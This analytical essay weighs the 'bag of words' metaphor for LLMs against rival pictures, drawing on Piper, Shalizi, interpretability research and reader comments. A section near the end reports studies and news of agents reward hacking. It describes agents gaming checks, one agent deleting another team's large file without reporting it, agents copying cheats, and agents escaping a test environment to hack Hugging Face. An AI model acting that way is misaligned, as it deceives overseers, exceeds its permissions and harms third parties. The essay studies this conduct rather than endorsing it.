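In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper attacks an Atlantic piece by Tyler Austin Harper, who had written that LLMs produce text by making statistical guesses about the next word, without thinking. Piper calls this "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false but leave well-read people with the wrong idea.

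Piper installed GPT-2, a base model from 2019, and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued with an invented president who resigned amid criticism and entered Congress in 1887. When Piper asked for an answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the request as part of a story and wrote about the old documents of a Mrs. Taylor. Claude responded to such a request with a clumsy but recognisable poem about Rutherford B. Hayes. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from work developers do after building the next-token predictor.

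The comparison doesn't show this, because GPT-2 differs from Claude in many ways besides later training. It is much older and far smaller than any current chatbot, and Piper admits that it is a very weak model. A fairer test would ask one large model the same questions before and after post-training, with the base model's prompt written as a quiz so that an answer is the natural continuation.

A reader of Piper's article replied that every LLM is a next-token predictor at every stage, that later training only shifts the predictions, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. I think the reader is right about the mechanism, but a shift in the predictions can matter a great deal. Suppose a base model writes a working program for some task once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 900 in 1,000. The base model could already write the program, but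 a user would need 1,000 attempts on average to get it, compared with about 1.1 after the training.

"Prediction" is also not quite the right word once reinforcement learning has shifted the model's probabilities towards outputs that score well. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose view of LLMs is close to Mastroianni's, grants in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that developers can deliberately train a model to depart from the patterns in its training text, and he thinks the possibilities are huge.

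Piper also points out that a chatbot can write very surprising text on request, which seems odd for a machine that only produces likely text. This argument is weaker, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it.

Readers of Mastroianni's essay had the same dispute. One said that reinforcement learning guides the models, and that they might find ways of earning reward that people can't understand. Another replied that reinforcement learning often just produces "a slightly more polite bag of words". That fairly describes training that mostly improves a chatbot's manners, but not training on programs and proofs that software can check. Mastroianni could count words as relevant if they are likely to score well, but he would then have to give up his simple rule about how much people have written.

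### A crash outside the caves

On Hacker News, the user cowsandmilk objected that chatbots now search the web, run programs and use tools to look for better answers. Developers call such a system an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps. The software carries out each command the model writes and adds the result to the text, as it does with web pages, so an agent can work with words that were never in its training data.

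Piper proposes a rival rule for predicting what agents do, which is that people should expect Claude to do "what a very smart, very motivated human would do" on almost any computer task. In Piper's example, Piper was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to modify the video game *Pathfinder: Wrath of the Righteous*. The game crashed when Piper's character left some caves. Piper told Claude about the crash and said a screenshot of the error message was on the desktop.

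| Stage | Bag of words | Smart, motivated human | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing about the crash | Lists common remedies, such as updating drivers | Opens the screenshot | Claude found the latest screenshot and read it |
| Reading the error message | Repairs it if people have often written about such errors | Works out which change caused it | Claude explained the cause and reported a fix |
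| Checking the repair | No clear prediction | Leaves the caves again to see | Piper replayed the game, and it worked |

The human picture does much better at the first stage. Nobody picturing a bag would expect it to look for a file. A defender of the bag picture could say that the bag contains many accounts of programmers reading error messages, so reading one is the relevant next step. That is probably part of the explanation, but it is hard to imagine anyone predicting this without first asking what a programmer would do.

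The pictures give nearly the same prediction at the second stage, because programmers write about error messages more than most things. A rarer error would distinguish the pictures better. Even the human picture doesn't fully predict the last stage, since a careful programmer would have wanted to see the game run before calling it fixed.

This was one success, chosen by someone making a case. A reader of Piper's article had asked a Claude model, through a different coding tool, to add a major feature to a project. Some of the bugs took so long to track down that the reader at best broke even. Another reader called Piper's rule hyperbolic and wouldn't trust Claude Code with unfamiliar software unless the software had extensive documentation. Someone who pictured the model as a bag of words would be cautious for the same reason. The rule also predicts poorly on visual puzzles that people find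 easy and leading models often get wrong. It seems to predict how an agent will approach a programming task much better than where the agent will make mistakes.

### Planning a rhyme

Shalizi goes further than Mastroianni and denies that LLMs are reasoning or planning systems. Researchers can test this by looking at what happens inside a model while it writes.

One commenter at Experimental History linked to a study that did so, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by current standards. A single unit in a neural network can be hard to interpret, so they trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculation using "features", units that mostly respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word.

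They then gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second.

This alone might have been a coincidence, since carrots suggest rabbits anyway. So Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly up to "green", so the planned word was affecting the words before it.

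This is good evidence that a model can plan while producing one token at a time. Training helps explain this ability, because poems in the training text rhyme and a network can predict the middle of a line better if it has some idea of how the line will end. Shalizi could still describe this as only prediction, but he would have to accept that prediction sometimes includes planning.

The finding concerns a plan a few words long, and is little evidence of whether a model has goals that last beyond a conversation. The second network only approximates the model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are the ones that worked.

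Henry Farrell and Shalizi, who are sceptical of machine minds, concede in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that many details of how LLMs work remain opaque. The newsletter Today in Tabs, also sceptical, rejected the idea that LLMs are black boxes, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy had written a complete one in 200 lines of Python. But those lines only show how to train and run a model, not what billions of numbers end up doing once training has adjusted them, just as the rules of chess don't explain why a grandmaster gave up a bishop.

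### Atoms, gliders and people

*Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), an essay by a writer at the University of Virginia, objects to the word "just" in "just next-token prediction". It argues that a person is also "just" a bag of atoms that obey the laws of physics, which is true but useless for predicting what the person will do. The essay borrows the physicist Sean Carroll's account of emergence, in which a large-scale theory has its own vocabulary and rules but is compatible with the small-scale theory beneath it. For example, astronomers can predict the Earth's path around the Sun from its position, velocity and centre of mass, without knowing where each atom is.

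In the Hacker News discussion of *Bag of words, have mercy on us*, Kim_Bruning made a related point using John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Movement isn't part of the rules, but one pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict where the glider will be after 400 steps without applying the rules.

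These arguments show that a true description of the mechanism can leave out what matters, but not that a chatbot resembles a person. A hurricane is more than air molecules, and meteorologists have their own vocabulary for it, but it has no beliefs. Anyone who claims that words like "wants" and "believes" apply to a chatbot has to show that those words help predict what it does.

The objection also works better against Harper than against Mastroianni, whose metaphor leaves out the mechanism much as the astronomer leaves out atoms. Mastroianni and the Virginia essay therefore agree that a useful description can ignore the small parts. The remaining question is which large-scale description predicts best.

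A reader of Experimental History objected that the metaphor fits humans equally well. Someone with a traumatic childhood who is prone to violence could be said to have a small "bag of reactions", and the remedy is to enlarge it by teaching them other ways to handle conflict. If so, the metaphor can't show that chatbots differ from people. But Mastroianni can show this from the mistakes chatbots make, and he needs the metaphor only to predict their behavior better than picturing them as people does. The same reader found it useful to be as polite and talkative with chatbots as with people. Mastroianni could explain this by saying that a fuller question draws better words from the bag.

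Today in Tabs gives a different reason for distinguishing people from models. Its author watched three children learn what a cat is from at most half a dozen pictures, whereas early image-recognition systems needed a vast number. This is decent evidence that people and models learn differently, though a toddler has also had many months of practice at seeing. It is weaker evidence about what either can do after learning.

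### Would a bag of words cheat?

The reader who warned that the metaphor would be dangerously wrong for future AI argued that brains don't work by magic, so computers will someday be able to do whatever brains do, perhaps soon and perhaps not for decades. Another reader called this a materialist belief and urged caution. People don't need to settle that argument to ask whether the metaphor prepares them for existing systems.

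Cheating by agents is a good test of the bag-of-words picture. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a check without properly doing the task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test also counts crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

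The bag metaphor gives some reason to expect cheating, since people have written a great deal about cheats and shortcuts. But it gives no reason to expect such large differences between models. Google's models scored 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen) and 62.8% (a third model). The third is unlikely to have had nearly eight times as much text about cheating in its training data as the first.

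Reinforcement learning is a more likely explanation. Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass an automatic check 40% of the time and cheats pass 95% of the time. If training gives one point for every pass, a cheat earns 0.95 points on average and an honest attempt earns 0.40, so training makes cheating more common. How much a model cheats would then depend on how well its developers' checks detect cheating and on what else they reward.

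The bag-of-words picture better explains how cheating spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A person would normally take a colleague's rejected cheat as a warning. But if we picture the model as a machine that continues text, the cheat is a detailed example of what to write next, and the word "rejected" may not outweigh it.

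But 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no teammate to copy. They knew only that work passing the visible tests would count. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on a new problem with an empty record 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen only an empty record. The agents that saw a cheat seem to have learned something more general than a particular piece of code.

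Watching for cheating is a very good habit with AI agents, although Mastroianni treats it as one of the social habits that people wrongly bring to chatbots. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Someone who pictured the agents as clever, unscrupulous contractors would have been better prepared for this than someone who pictured them as bags of words.

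Shalizi wrote in 2025 that worrying about LLMs growing into uncontrollable intelligences made as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. But unlike card catalogues, LLM agents have broken into other companies' computers. Shalizi could fairly answer that they did so only because people had connected a text generator to tools, and that tools don't give it desires. The owner of a hacked server still has the same problem whether or not the model has desires.

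### Libraries, markets and parrots

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues present the most developed view of this kind in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025). They think it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents, and compare them instead with writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others know, and with markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise that knowledge. A price, for example, compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number that a buyer can use without knowing those facts. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training text, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

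Farrell and colleagues predict, much as Mastroianni does, that models will be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. But their account also helps explain how a model can compose a letter, which a bag of words can't do. In the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) argued that generative AI works by formula, that human culture is fairly formulaic too, and that this is OK. A model that has learned the usual form of an application letter can fill it with new details.

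The comparison with bureaucracies also explains cheating better. An office may meet a target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, without any one person wanting that. So a system can do harm and game its targets without having a mind of its own, a possibility that neither the bag nor the little guy suggests.

The view also has weaknesses. Farrell and colleagues wrote that making models bigger won't turn them into intelligent agents, and that systems able to revise their picture of the world and set new goals were still very far off. They allowed that such systems could exist one day, since human brains can do both. But an agent that changes its plan after reading an error message already does a little of this, at least within a task somebody else has set.

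Some readers defend Mastroianni's metaphor because it is easy to use. One at Experimental History thought a simple mental model was very valuable as long as people called it a metaphor and didn't claim that AI really is that way. Another reader, who had several criticisms of the essay, agreed that a good model has to be simpler and easier to use than the thing it describes. On Hacker News, FarmerPotato found the bag metaphor ridiculous but useful for showing how absurd it is to picture AI as a person.

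Several readers thought the bag was much like the "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Bender and her co-authors described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" (quoted by reincantamentox in *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*) without access to what those forms refer to. Both metaphors imply that there is no person behind the text. But the parrot metaphor is a claim about meaning, from a paper that also covered the environmental harm and financial costs of large models. Mastroianni's metaphor is mainly advice for ordinary users about what to expect, and it could be good advice even if models understood some of what they produce.

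Mastroianni's "bag of words" also differs in tone from "stochastic parrot." By about 2023, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors*, people were using "stochastic parrot" more to show which side they were on than to make an argument. Underwood describes the cultural technology view as a somewhat more positive response to the same machines. Mastroianni's metaphor is closer to that view, since he compares AI to cranes and backhoes, which people are generally glad to have.
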